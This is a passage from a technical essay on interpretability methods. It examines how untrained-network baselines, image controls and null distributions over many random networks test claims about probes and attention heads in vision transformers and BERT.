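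This interpretation is reasonable, but the size of the gap depends on the task. When the probe had to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, ELMo's second layer scored 84.5% and the untrained network 79.9%. A word's identity is often enough to determine its part of speech, but it is much less useful for working out the structure of the sentence.

Pimentel and colleagues question what control tasks measure, because a lookup table with no learned parameters solves them almost perfectly by returning the tag each word had in the training data and the most common tag for new words. They also object to choosing probes by selectivity, because this favours probes that are bad at memorising, and memorising words is part of knowing a language. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found control tasks almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments, to the alternative that Pimentel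 and colleagues proposed. The disagreement about how to choose a probe remains.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan found a more practical problem when they compared ordinary probes with a method that trains a set of input vectors to make GPT-2 itself output the label. On the trained model, this method scored 94.3% on real tags and 74.5% on random ones, which gave it the lowest selectivity of the three methods they tested. This control task suggested that the method learned a great deal by itself. But on a GPT-2 with random weights, it scored only 13.1% on real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, which suggested that it learned almost nothing by itself.

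They then ran the control task on the random network, and accuracy dropped for all three methods, from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the vectors, as well as on the probe's capacity. Hewitt and Liang already rely on this when they compare layers, since they treat low control accuracy as a sign that word identity is harder to read.

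The gap between trained and untrained networks on real tags also differs greatly, from 0.3 points for ELMo to about 51 for GPT-2. Much of this difference may come from the word vectors, which were trained in the ELMo baseline and random in the GPT-2 baseline. The probes also differed. The linear probe on GPT-2 read only the last of 12 layers and trained for a single pass through the data. A random GPT-2 still gives each word a distinct vector at its input, so the low score reflects how hard the information is to read out.

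Control tasks are harder to design for images than for text. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply them beyond properties of single words, and image patches, unlike words, rarely repeat exactly. One could sort patches into a few hundred types by their pixels, assign each type to a random group, and train the probe to predict whether two patches belong to the same group. This would test the probe's capacity to learn arbitrary rules about pixels. An untrained network might do very well on this task, since its early layers preserve pixel differences. A researcher should therefore fit the probe with all four combinations of trained or random weights and real or random labels.

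### Dimensions shared by 162 models

Researchers sometimes argue that a feature must be meaningful because many networks share it. They can test this argument with untrained networks, which can share features without having learned anything.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 models and took each model's vectors from its second-to-last layer. For each model, it calculated the similarity between every pair of images and reduced these similarities to 50 dimensions. Every image has a score of zero or greater on each dimension. Images of animals might score high on one dimension, and images of red things on another.

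They then matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one, choosing the matching with the greatest total agreement. Agreement is the squared cosine similarity between two dimensions' values across the images. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its matches in all other models.

Because all the values are zero or positive, even unrelated dimensions have some similarity. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the order of the images in one model, which breaks the image-by-image correspondence between models but keeps the distribution of values. After correction, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means every model has the dimension. Scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54.

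Comparing against shuffled images does not rule out agreement based on pixels. Two networks that both separate bright pictures from dark ones will agree much better on the original images than on shuffled ones, even if both have random weights. Comparisons with random noise, image pixels and untrained networks are therefore essential. All three scored near the floor of the measure, so the dimensions common to trained models do not simply come from pixels or architecture.

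The untrained networks shared dimensions with one another, but these predicted human similarity judgements only slightly better than guessing. Shared dimensions are therefore poor evidence of learning unless the researcher also checks which dimensions untrained networks share. Here, the dimensions shared among trained networks seem to differ from those shared among untrained ones.

Human raters found 78% of the trained models' least universal dimensions uninterpretable, compared with only 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped images by an object or concept, alone or together with visual appearance. Purely visual dimensions, such as colour or texture, were about equally common at every level of universality. If shared pixel statistics were the main reason the models agreed, visual dimensions should have become more common as universality rose.

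Training alone does not guarantee a high universality score. Scores were low overall for the study's 25 networks that shared an architecture and training images but were trained on different tasks. The network trained to remove noise from images scored lowest, and the one trained to classify objects scored highest. In another group, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for networks trained on varied objects. A trained network that scores close to an untrained baseline may have learned a great deal that this measure does not capture.

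These results concern the second-to-last layer, where pixel information has passed through many steps, and provide little evidence about layer 0. The researchers repeated the human ratings at three earlier depths and found that the dimensions became more conceptual with depth, so the gain over pixel baselines should be smaller in earlier layers.

### Closure in an untrained convolutional network

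An untrained network can also score above zero when researchers have controlled for pixel similarity. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019) studied closure, the tendency to see separated fragments as one complete figure. Their main network was Inception, a convolutional network, which applies small filters at every location in an image.

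They made three kinds of picture: a complete triangle ($c$), its three corners with the sides between them missing ($a$), and the same corners turned so that they no longer suggest a triangle ($d$). With $f$ for the network's vector and $s$ for cosine similarity, the closure score for one set of pictures is

$$C = s(f(a), f(c)) - s(f(d), f(c)).$$

A positive score means that the network represents the aligned corners as more like the complete triangle than the turned ones are. Aligned corners would normally share more pixels with the triangle too. Kim and colleagues therefore always gave the triangle a different orientation and position from the fragments, so that raw pixels would not favor the aligned corners.

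Inception trained on photographs showed closure, which grew stronger as the visible parts of the sides got longer. With its initial random weights, the network showed a weaker but clearly positive effect. The effect held across many sets of pictures, and a smaller convolutional architecture gave the same pattern in 8 to 10 networks with different starting weights.

Pixels probably explain why the untrained layer-0 heads in ViTs score above 1, but they are less likely to explain the closure effect that Kim and colleagues found in untrained networks. They attribute it to the architecture, and another of their experiments supports this. When they trained small convolutional and fully connected networks to similar accuracy on three kinds of object, only the convolutional networks showed closure.

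The images may still contain a simpler cue. A complete triangle and aligned corners both keep all their lines within the triangle's outline, whereas turning the corners makes some lines point outwards. A random network that blurs the picture could respond to this difference in layout without completing any shape. The cue would also get stronger with longer lines, as the closure score does. Calculating the score on blurred versions of the images would test this.

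Networks trained on unnatural images make a gain harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues trained one Inception network on white noise and another on photographs with rearranged pixels. Neither network showed closure. Both started from the kind of random weights that give a positive score, so training had removed the effect.

Training can therefore reduce an untrained network's score as well as add to it. If an untrained network scores 0.1 and a trained one scores 0.4, training might have erased the original effect and produced all of the 0.4 in another way. The difference of 0.3 shows how much training changed the score, but not how much of the 0.4 comes from the architecture and how much from training.

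Training on photographs with shuffled labels still gave a positive closure effect, though a weaker one than training with correct labels. The contrast with the white-noise result suggests that the structure of the photographs was enough to preserve or create some closure without correct labels.

### The same-object probe

Li and colleagues used their two-patch probe to argue that ViTs acquire object binding through training. They compared seven trained networks on ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. The table gives each network's highest accuracy at any layer and the depth of that layer, from 0 (first) to 1 (last).

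| Network | Accuracy (%) | Depth of best layer | Gain over always answering "different" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 0.78 | 17.6 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 0.77 | 16.2 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5 | 0.82 | 14.9 |
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 1.00 | 14.1 |
| ImageNet ViT-L | 84.2 | 0.39 | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9 | 0.65 | 10.3 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3 | 0.13 | 3.7 |

A probe trained on random vectors should score about 72.6%, the trivial baseline, because without information about the image it can do no better than always give the more common answer. The simple threshold on the distance between patch embeddings scores 77.16%. Its gain over the trivial baseline is about a quarter of DINOv2-Large's and larger than MAE's. Li and colleagues describe the rule as capturing dataset statistics but do not say which layer the embeddings came from. The rule is a baseline for pixels and position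 if they used the input to layer 0, but embeddings from a late layer would already include some of what DINOv2 learned.

Their case for learning depends on MAE's weak result. It holds only if an untrained network would score no higher than MAE, and they report no untrained ViT. This can't be assumed, because the closure experiments show that training on unsuitable material can push a score below its starting point. MAE's training could similarly have made same-object information harder for this probe to decode. MAE's best layer is about the fourth of 24, close to the input, and its accuracy stays near the trivial baseline throughout. The weakness may also be specific to photographs, since a smaller MAE scored 99.0% on Tartaglini and Lepori's blobs.

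Some of the differences between models may come from how they received the images. DINOv2 processed each photograph whole, as a grid of 37 by 37 patches. For CLIP, Li and colleagues enlarged the photograph and cut it into regions of 224 by 224 pixels, so each region covered 16 by 16 patches, or 19% of the grid. If they treated MAE the same way, it processed 14 by 14 patches at a time, about 14% of the grid. A network cannot use parts of an object that lie outside the region it is processing. This could explain some of DINOv2's lead, but not why MAE did worse than the ImageNet ViT-L, which has the same patch size and presumably received the same regions.

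DINOv2 probably did learn much of its signal. If the architecture explained the result, an untrained ViT would reach about 90%, far above the distance rule. In *Objects as Addresses*, a head score that was high in trained DINOv2 was close to chance in an untrained network. A fitted probe could recover more than a head score, but 90% would be surprising.

The conclusion is less certain for the other networks. If an untrained ViT-L scored 77%, the ImageNet model would have gained about 7 points from training and CLIP about 6. If it scored 83%, both gains would nearly disappear. Testing one untrained network for each patch size and image format, on the same regions and with a separately tuned probe, would resolve this.

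Li and colleagues also examined an image that distinguishes pixel matching from binding better than their accuracy figures do. It shows two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as those of the red cars and the boat's hull, as one would expect from pixel matching. In the middle layers, it increasingly distinguished the individual objects, even where their patches had identical pixels. In later layers, it began to treat all the red cars as one. This is good evidence that the grouping changes with depth, although it comes from a single constructed image.

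A related analysis used four identical cars placed in the same way on the patch grid. Li and colleagues subtracted the vectors of one car from those of the other three, patch by patch, and found that the differences formed three separate clusters. They interpret these as representations of the individual objects. But at the input to layer 0, subtracting the vectors of two identical patches cancels the pixels exactly and leaves

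$$(xE + p_B) - (xE + p_A) = p_B - p_A,$$

the difference between two position vectors. In a trained network, nearby places have similar position vectors, so moving every patch of a car by the same distance may change them all in a similar way. The clusters could then be present before any attention takes place. Running the analysis on the input to layer 0 of the trained DINOv2 would show how much of the separation comes from position alone. An untrained network with independent random position vectors would miss this effect, because equal shifts would give unrelated differences.

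## Controlling the images when scoring a single head

An untrained network can show that part of a score requires no learning, but not which property of the images produces that part. To find out, a researcher has to change the images. For example, if an early head links the patches of a red bus, repainting the front half of the bus blue shows whether the head was matching colours.

### Cues that can imitate learned structure

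The table lists the cues most likely to give a head a high same-object score even when the head does not represent objects, with an image control for each cue.

| Cue | Why it raises the score | Control | What the control leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and brightness | Patches of one object often share a colour | Give both objects the same colours | Texture, arrangement of pixels, position |
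| Texture | Fur or brickwork covers a whole object | Use flat-coloured shapes, or the same texture on both objects | Colour, outlines, position |
| Distance | Nearby patches usually belong to one object | Compare same-object and different-object pairs at equal distances | Direction, appearance |
| Direction | Two patches of a standing person tend to lie one above the other, while two people stand side by side | Match the exact offset in rows and columns | Location in the image, appearance |
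| Category | Zebra patches look more like each other than like a car | Take different-object pairs from two objects of one category | Differences between individuals, such as clothing |
| Figure against background | Objects tend to differ in colour from their surroundings | Use only pairs in which both patches lie on objects | Differences between the objects |

Some heads in trained networks rely on such cues. In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) plotted each head's queries and keys together, so that patches with a strong match lie close to each other. They fed artificial images containing only gradients of colour or brightness to a ViT with 32-pixel patches. One head sorted the patches by hue and another by brightness, regardless of position. On images of wave patterns, one head sorted patches by the spacing and angle of the waves.

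Gradient images make the cue easy to identify because little else in them varies. But finding the keys sorted by hue is weak evidence of learning. A random head's keys roughly preserve the distances between patches, so they would also be sorted by hue if the patches differed only in hue. The attention maps are stronger evidence, because patches attended most to others of the same colour, and random heads show no such preference on average.

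Other heads respond mainly to position. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) shifted every attention map to put the reading patch at the centre, then averaged the maps over 5,000 photographs, which blurs out the content of individual pictures. They found that all six trained ViTs have heads that attend to a fixed offset from the reading patch, such as the patch directly to its left. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) also describes heads in lower layers whose attention patterns hardly change from one image to the next.

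Colour can also separate a figure from its background. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, trained transformers whose patches were single pixels. In a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, they found attention maps for the central pixel in the first four layers that already picked out the foreground object. They point out that low-level signals such as RGB values are enough to do this effectively. In layer 0 of such a network, each input vector holds only one pixel's three colour values and its position. Choosing the central pixel also helps, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

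### Matching pairs by category and offset

*Objects as Addresses* controls four of the cues at once: category, background, distance and direction. Each same-object pair consists of two patches from one object, and each different-object pair consists of patches from two objects of the same category in the same photograph, such as two zebras. Category and background cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair, because all the patches lie on objects and both patches in a pair have the same category. Distance and direction cannot distinguish them either, because the test contains equal numbers of both kinds for every offset, such as three patches across and one down.

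The researchers used 102 photographs from the Pascal VOC collection to choose a layer and head for each measure, then tested the choice on 101 others from that collection and on 1,414 photographs from COCO. A patch counted as part of an object only if the object covered at least 60% of it. They calculated an AUC for each photograph and averaged these values, so a photograph with thousands of pairs had no more influence than one with 24.

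On COCO, nearness alone gives an AUC of .79, which offset matching reduces to chance. Category is an even stronger cue. When the researchers drew pairs without restrictions, as Li and colleagues had, knowing whether two patches shared a category gave an AUC of .948 on the VOC photographs. In their reconstruction of the original test on ADE20K, only 1% of pairs came from two different objects of the same category, so the same-object probe's 90.2% accuracy is very little evidence that DINOv2 can tell two buses apart.

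The choice of pairs also determines which head looks best. With unrestricted pairs, the similarity between keys in one head of layer 11 (counting from 1) scored highest in DINOv2. This head responded to both buses in an image with two buses. Once the researchers removed background pairs, attention in a head of layer 10 scored highest. Key similarity in a head of layer 9 had an AUC of .82 without offset matching and .63 with it, so about 60% of its advantage over guessing came from distance and direction.

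The table gives the results on the 101 held-out photographs with all the controls in place. "Patch vectors" is the cosine similarity between whole vectors after a layer, and "values" is the cosine similarity between the values of one head.

| Trained ViT | Patch vectors | Values | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | .593 | .598 | .627 |
| DINOv2 | .563 | .636 | .795 |
| DINOv2 with registers | .584 | .605 | .791 |
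| DINOv3 | .605 | .596 | .810 |
| MAE | .621 | .700 | .812 |
| CLIP | .627 | .648 | .779 |
| SigLIP | .550 | .581 | .737 |
| ImageNet classifier | .596 | .598 | .648 |

In all eight networks, attention separates objects of the same category better than the patch vectors do, though only slightly in DINO and the ImageNet classifier. This comparison does not control for colour. One bus may be red and another white, and two people rarely wear the same clothes, so patches from the same object will often match in colour better than patches from different objects.

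Exact matching discards many pairs. A looser method sorts pairs into bins by distance, measures the effect within each bin and averages the results. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used bins to study a same-object probe. The probe was worse at rejecting different-object pairs when both objects had the same class, by 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. The gap was still 12.6 points after matching for distance and 13.1 after matching for object size. A simple rule based on cosine similarity showed a gap of only 4.8 to 6.0 points, so general resemblance doesn't fully explain why the probe confuses class with identity. Size was also a confound, because partly hidden objects seemed to score 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones until Singal controlled for it.

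Singal also measured how the probe's output for same-object pairs changes with distance. On COCO it fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart, and a fitted curve levelled off at about 0.43. Singal expects the decline, since nearby patches have similar features, and takes the plateau as a sign of binding that does not depend on distance. But because the curve contains only same-object pairs, a probe that gave 0.43 to every distant pair, whatever the objects, would produce the same curve. Measuring different-object pairs at the same distances would show whether the probe's output still differs between the two kinds of pair.

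### Identical copies

Pasting two copies of one object into a picture removes colour, texture and category differences together. *Objects as Addresses* did this with three zebras on three backgrounds. For each patch $i$, the researchers calculated an "attention address", the average position it reads from:

$$\mu_i = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}\, p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the row and column of patch $j$ and $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ is the attention weight, rescaled to sum to 1 over the image patches.

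In all nine pictures, the selected heads of DINOv2 and DINOv3 gave the two copies separate addresses. When the researchers moved one copy, its address in DINOv2 shifted by an average of 4.68 patches, while the other copy's shifted by 0.98. In DINOv3, the average shifts were 4.61 and 1.22 patches. These heads are in layer 10 of 12, whereas near the top of the network Li and colleagues' probe could no longer separate identical cars.

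A head that matched only appearance would fail this test, because patches on either zebra would read equally from both zebras and so have the same address. A nearest-neighbour head would pass, because its addresses always lie beside the reading patch. Two zebras in different places would therefore have different addresses, and moving a zebra would move its address.

The researchers ruled out that explanation with the matched pairs. They replaced each attention map with one that depended only on distance and had the same average reading distance as the real head. In DINOv2, addresses from these artificial maps had an AUC of .518, against .870 for the real maps. Attention maps from another photograph gave .523. In all eight networks, both substitutes stayed between .499 and .529. The case for these heads needs both tests because the matched pairs control for position but not appearance, and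 the copies do the reverse.

A further test makes colour matching an unlikely explanation in ordinary photographs. In 215 COCO pictures of several people, the researchers compared pairs of different body parts from one person, such as the head and the torso, with pairs of the same two parts from different people at the same offset. A face and a shirt seldom have the same colour, so matching colours would rarely link the two parts of one person. Addresses in DINOv2 separated the two kinds of pair with an AUC of .935, against .651 for the patch vectors.

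The opposite test puts one patch into different surroundings. A vision scientist whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed suggested showing the same vertical stripes on a zebra and on an umbrella to see whether attention changes. In layer 0, patches have not yet exchanged information, so two patches in fixed positions have the same query–key score in any picture. Their attention weight can change only because it also depends on the scores of other patches. A layer-0 head can therefore compare the edge fragments in two patches, but it cannot detect whether they belong to a longer outline.

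### The untrained network in *Objects as Addresses*

The researchers did run an untrained network, with one random seed, but only for a measure they call the spatial request. To calculate it, they averaged the keys at each place in the grid over the 102 development photographs and fitted a quadratic function of row and column to these averages. A patch's spatial request is the set of five dot products between its query and the fitted vectors. It describes where the patch would read if keys depended only on position.

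The untrained network scored near chance on this measure, as would be expected. If its position vectors were independent random draws, as is usual, they contained no smooth pattern to fit, and the only regularities in its average keys would come from the photographs, such as skies that make the top of a picture brighter. The result supports the claim that the smooth spatial pattern is learned, but it does not show how an untrained network would score on the matched pairs using attention or key similarity.

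Key similarity needs that comparison most. For a random key matrix with 64 rows and weight spread $s$, the average dot product of two keys is

$$\mathbb{E}[k_i^\top k_j] = 64\, s^2\, h_i^\top h_j .$$

Two patches therefore have similar keys when their own vectors are similar, and in layer 0 those vectors mostly reflect pixel values. Random heads have no shared tendency to attend to similar patches, but they all give more similar keys to patches of similar colour. If the two buses in a picture differ in colour, an untrained network could score above .5 on key similarity even with matched pairs. The layer-9 head of DINOv2 kept an AUC of .63 after matching, and an untrained network's score would show how much of the .13 above chance could come from colour.

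### A design for contour heads

Tartaglini and Lepori's rotated control rules out heads that match average colour or attend to a fixed neighbour, but it doesn't rule out every simpler alternative to a contour head. The head in *AttentionViz* that sorted wave patterns by angle suggests another alternative, a head that links edges running in the same direction whether or not they join. Four comparisons would distinguish a contour head from this and the other alternatives.

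The target patch is immediately to the right of the reading patch, and both are 16 pixels wide. Only the target changes between the two conditions. The score is the reading patch's attention to the target in the first condition divided by its attention to the target in the second, and it can fall below 1.

1. **Blank.** The whole image is white. Divide the attention to the right-hand neighbour by the attention to a patch four places away.
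2. **Turned.** A horizontal edge, black above and white below, runs through both patches. In the second image, the target has made a quarter turn.
3. **Recoloured.** The same edge runs through both patches. In the second image, the white part of the target is red.
4. **Slanted.** The edge climbs from the bottom left corner of the reading patch to halfway up its right side, with white below. In the first image, the target continues the climb to its top right corner. In the second, the target is an exact copy of the reading patch, so the edge starts again from the bottom and the outline breaks.

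The next table gives the scores of idealised heads. Each head triples its attention when its cue is present, except for two whose scores come from the earlier calculations. The pixel-matching head compares patches directly with a diagonal strength of 0.02, and the untrained head has a weight spread of 0.02. The entries for the untrained head are typical factors, and it is equally likely to multiply or divide by them.

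| Head | Blank | Turned | Recoloured | Slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average colour | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Pixel matching | 1 | 6.8 | 3.6 | 0.15 |
| Edge direction | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Contour | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Untrained, layer 0 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

On the turned patch, a contour head scores the same as an edge-direction head, and a pixel-matching head scores higher than both. Only the slanted edge distinguishes the contour head from all the trained alternatives, because there the patch that continues the outline looks different from the reading patch beside it. The continuing patch is 75% white and the reading patch is 25% white, and they agree on half their pixels. A head that matches colours or pixels attends more to the copy. A floor of 1 would raise its scores of 0.33 and 0.15 to 1, and the result would no longer show that the head was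 matching appearance.

Tartaglini and Lepori's tuning curves already provide some of this evidence. As the target's edge moves out of alignment, an edge-direction head should keep responding until the edge leaves the patch. Their top heads' responses instead decline gradually, as a pixel-matching head's would.

A real contour head may well attend only to adjacent patches, and so also score above 1 on the blank image. That score is not evidence against the head, because the target stays in one place in the other three comparisons. The blank image should be white rather than mid-grey, because mid-grey has the value 0 after the usual rescaling. The embedded pixels would then vanish, and normalisation would enlarge the small position vectors until they made up the whole input.

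Researchers should repeat the comparisons with several slopes and pairs of colours, and with the target on each side of the reading patch, since a head may attend in only one direction. Results from later layers need more care because the reading patch may already contain information from the target, so changing the target can alter the query as well as the key. The score then describes the network up to that layer, and the head may only be passing on a comparison that an earlier head made.

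### Why neither control replaces the other

Image controls remove only the cues that a researcher has thought of. For example, a random layer-0 head responds to the new arrangement of pixels when a patch is rotated, even though rotation seems to hold the pixel content fixed. An untrained network can expose cues the researcher missed, because any property of the images or the analysis that raises scores without learning can also raise the untrained network's score.

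Random heads can also pass image tests by luck. In the table, an untrained head's preferences on the turned and slanted edges are unrelated, so about a quarter of such heads, or about 3 of the 12 in a layer, favour the continuing outline in both. Their scores would typically be modest, but a researcher who tested only trained heads would not know that 1.5 is an ordinary score for random weights. Even a large and reliable effect on well-controlled images need not come from training. Kim and colleagues, for example, found such a closure effect in untrained convolutional networks.

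The untrained network has the opposite weakness, because it shows how much training raised a score but not which cue the head uses. If training changed a random layer-0 head into the pixel-matching head in the table, its score on the turned patch would be 6.8, far above the typical 1.5 of an untrained head. Testing more untrained networks would only make that difference more certain. The slanted edge would reveal the pixel matching, because the head would give the broken outline nearly seven times as much attention as the continuous one.

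## Testing many heads against many untrained networks

A single untrained network shows that random heads can score above 1, but not how high they can score. In the earlier example of a patch that is half white and half mid-grey, with a weight spread of 0.02, the best of the 12 heads in layer 0 scores between about 1.3 and 2.3 in nine out of ten untrained networks. A trained head that scores 1.8 would beat the best head in some of those networks but not in others. Researchers therefore need a null distribution, which is the spread of scores their analysis gives on networks known to lack the property. They can get one by running the analysis on many untrained networks.

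### Comparing the best with the best

Comparing head 5 of a trained layer with head 5 of an untrained one makes little sense. An initialiser normally draws all the heads in a layer by the same rule, so the number 5 only records where the weights are stored. Any other untrained head in the layer would be an equally valid baseline and would give a different result. The exception is the trained network's own starting weights, if the developers kept them, because the trained head 5 developed from the head 5 in those weights.

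In practice, researchers score every head and then discuss the highest-scoring one. This selection raises the top score even when there is no real effect. If 5% of random heads pass some threshold, about 7 heads out of 144 will pass it by chance. In the example above, a score of 1.8 beats 97% of individual random heads, but about 30% of untrained layers contain at least one head that scores 1.8 or more.

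To correct for selecting the best of many heads, a researcher compares the highest score in the trained network with the highest score in each untrained network. The selection then inflates all of these scores alike.

Choosing a head on some images and scoring it on others only partly corrects for picking the best of many heads. New images remove the luck specific to the first images, but a random head's matrix is fixed, so part of its chance preference carries over. *Objects as Addresses*, for example, chose its heads on one set of photographs and tested them on another. A matching baseline would choose the best head of each untrained network on the first set and test it on the second.

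### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems, and demonstrates one with a BERT with random weights.

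The researchers fed this BERT 300 sentences from IMDb, a film review site, and averaged the word vectors of each sentence at every layer. They then checked whether the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some did, with p-values below 0.05, and a probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that doing so would remove the correlations.

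They consider other cases harder, where an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. Correcting for multiple tests cannot help there, because the effect is real. For instance, a random BERT still gives each word its own vector, and words like "awful" predict a bad review.

For such cases the paper recommends an explicit null model, which keeps the architecture but disrupts the mechanism that the researcher wants to explain. Random weights are one option among several. The researcher computes a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network and the same score $T_b$ on each of $B$ null networks. The p-value is

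$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the null networks that score at least as high as the trained one.

The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be another draw from the null distribution, so each of the $B+1$ networks would be equally likely to score highest, and the trained network would do so with probability $1/(B+1)$. Without the added 1, a trained network that beat every null network would get a p-value of 0, which no finite number of draws can justify.

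The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each. On sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The third task used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and its random networks kept the trained word vectors. These vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers clearly outperformed the random networks.

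These tests treat each layer separately, and 100 networks are too few to correct for testing several layers. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 12 layers would require a p-value of 0.0042, but the lowest p-value that 100 networks can give is 1/101, or 0.0099. The paper also claims that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain when the null networks have fully random weights. This is too strong, because a test at the 5% level still gives a false positive in up to one in 20 cases where there is no real effect.

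### How many untrained networks

With one untrained network, the formula cannot give a p-value below 0.5. Tartaglini and Lepori had one untrained network for each of their ImageNet classifiers, so by this test even a trained head with a score of 8 would not be significant. Their evidence for the later layers is stronger than this p-value indicates, because all 132 untrained heads in those layers scored 1, and a test on the maximum ignores the other heads' scores.

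The table gives the smallest number of untrained networks that can produce a significant result at the 5% level in a network with 12 layers of 12 heads.

| Trained score | Null score from each untrained network | Required p-value | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head chosen in advance | One head from the same layer | 0.05 | 19 |
| Best of all 144 heads | Best of all 144 heads | 0.05 | 19 |
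| Best head in layer 0, and best head in layers 1 to 11 | The same two maxima | 0.025 | 39 |
| Best head in each of 12 layers | Best head in the same layer | 0.0042 | 239 |
| Each of 144 heads separately | One head from the same layer | 0.00035 | 2,879 |

The last row needs about 150 times as many networks as the test of the overall maximum. Both tests can cover every head, because a researcher can compare each trained head, not just the best one, with the maximum from each untrained network. A head that beats all 19 of these maxima is significant at the 5% level, with no further correction needed for testing 144 heads.

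In an untrained ViT, the overall maximum will nearly always come from layer 0, where heads often score 1.6 or more. A trained layer-2 head that scores 1.5 would often fall below that maximum, even if every untrained layer-2 head scores 1. Taking one maximum for layer 0 and another for the remaining layers avoids this problem and requires only 39 untrained networks.

Using more than the minimum of 19 untrained networks is worthwhile because it makes a real difference easier to detect. Suppose a trained network's best head scores higher than the best heads of 99% of all possible untrained networks. With 19 untrained networks, it must score higher than all of their best heads to reach 0.05, and the chance of that is 83%. With 99, it can score lower than up to four of them and still reach 0.05, and the chance of that is more than 99%.

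Computing time is a minor concern because the null networks need no training and only have to process the images. For layer 0, a researcher can draw the patch embedding and the first layer's attention weights and leave out the other 11 layers.

A significant result applies only to the one trained network tested. To claim that training on ImageNet generally produces such heads, a researcher would need to test several networks trained from different starting weights.

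### Pooling heads from one layer

An ordinary initialiser draws all 12 heads in an untrained layer by the same rule, so their scores follow the same distribution. A researcher can pool these scores to show how a single random head tends to score. Twenty networks would give 240 scores for layer 0.

Pooling heads from different layers does not work, because heads in layer 0 score higher than the rest. Pooling also fails when the initialiser gives each head its own pattern, as the one by Zheng and colleagues does.

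Even where pooling is legitimate, the 12 heads are not independent evidence. They all read the same embedded patches. If a random embedding happened to push the aligned and rotated patches unusually far apart, every head in that layer would tend to show a larger effect. When the scores of any two heads in the same layer have a correlation of $\rho$, 12 heads are worth only

$$\frac{12}{1 + 11\rho}$$

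independent ones for estimating an average. This is 5.7 heads if $\rho$ is 0.1 and 1.8 if $\rho$ is 0.5.

The correlation $\rho$ should be small in layer 0, because a random embedding preserves squared pixel distances to within about 5%. It could be large in deeper layers, because the patch vectors may have converged further in one network than in another, which affects all the heads that take them as input. With 20 networks, a researcher can estimate $\rho$ by comparing how much scores vary within networks and between them.

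Whether the heads in a network are independent can decide whether a result is significant. Suppose a researcher compares one trained layer with one untrained layer, and the five highest scores among the 24 heads all belong to the trained one. If the heads were independent and training had no effect, this would happen 1.9% of the time. If the heads within each layer were so strongly correlated that one layer's heads always all outscored the other's, it would happen 50% of the time. Similarly, pooling the heads of 19 networks gives 228 null scores and an apparent minimum p-value of 0.004, but those scores come from only 19 networks.

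### Random networks in earlier studies of heads

Researchers studying individual heads have used random networks since at least 2019, but have given little thought to how many. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), the paper that introduced DINO, tested whether attention in the last layer outlines the objects in a photograph. The researchers kept the patches that received 60% of the attention and measured their overlap with the true objects by dividing the shared area by the combined area. The table shows this overlap as a percentage for a small ViT with two patch sizes.

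| Patch size | Random weights | Trained with labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| 8 pixels | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

The random score of 22% could arise without any response to objects. If an object fills about a quarter of the picture, a mask that keeps a random 60% of the patches would also score about 22%.

The masks shown for the two trained models come from the best head, but the caption gives no selection rule for the random network. This hardly matters for DINO, which leads the random network by about 23 points. But the 8-pixel network trained with labels leads by only 1.9 points, and choosing its best head could account for that lead if the random network's score is an average over heads.

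*Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (2021) compared the six heads in DINO's last layer and found that head 4 located objects well while the others did much worse, so it used head 4 in its main comparison. It also tested a rule that needs no labels, which picks for each image the box that overlaps most with the other heads' boxes. This rule did 1 point better than head 4, so DINO's result does not depend on using the labels to choose a head.

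Walmer and colleagues measured a similar overlap at every layer and plotted the best head from each layer. The matching baseline is the best head in the same layer of each untrained network.

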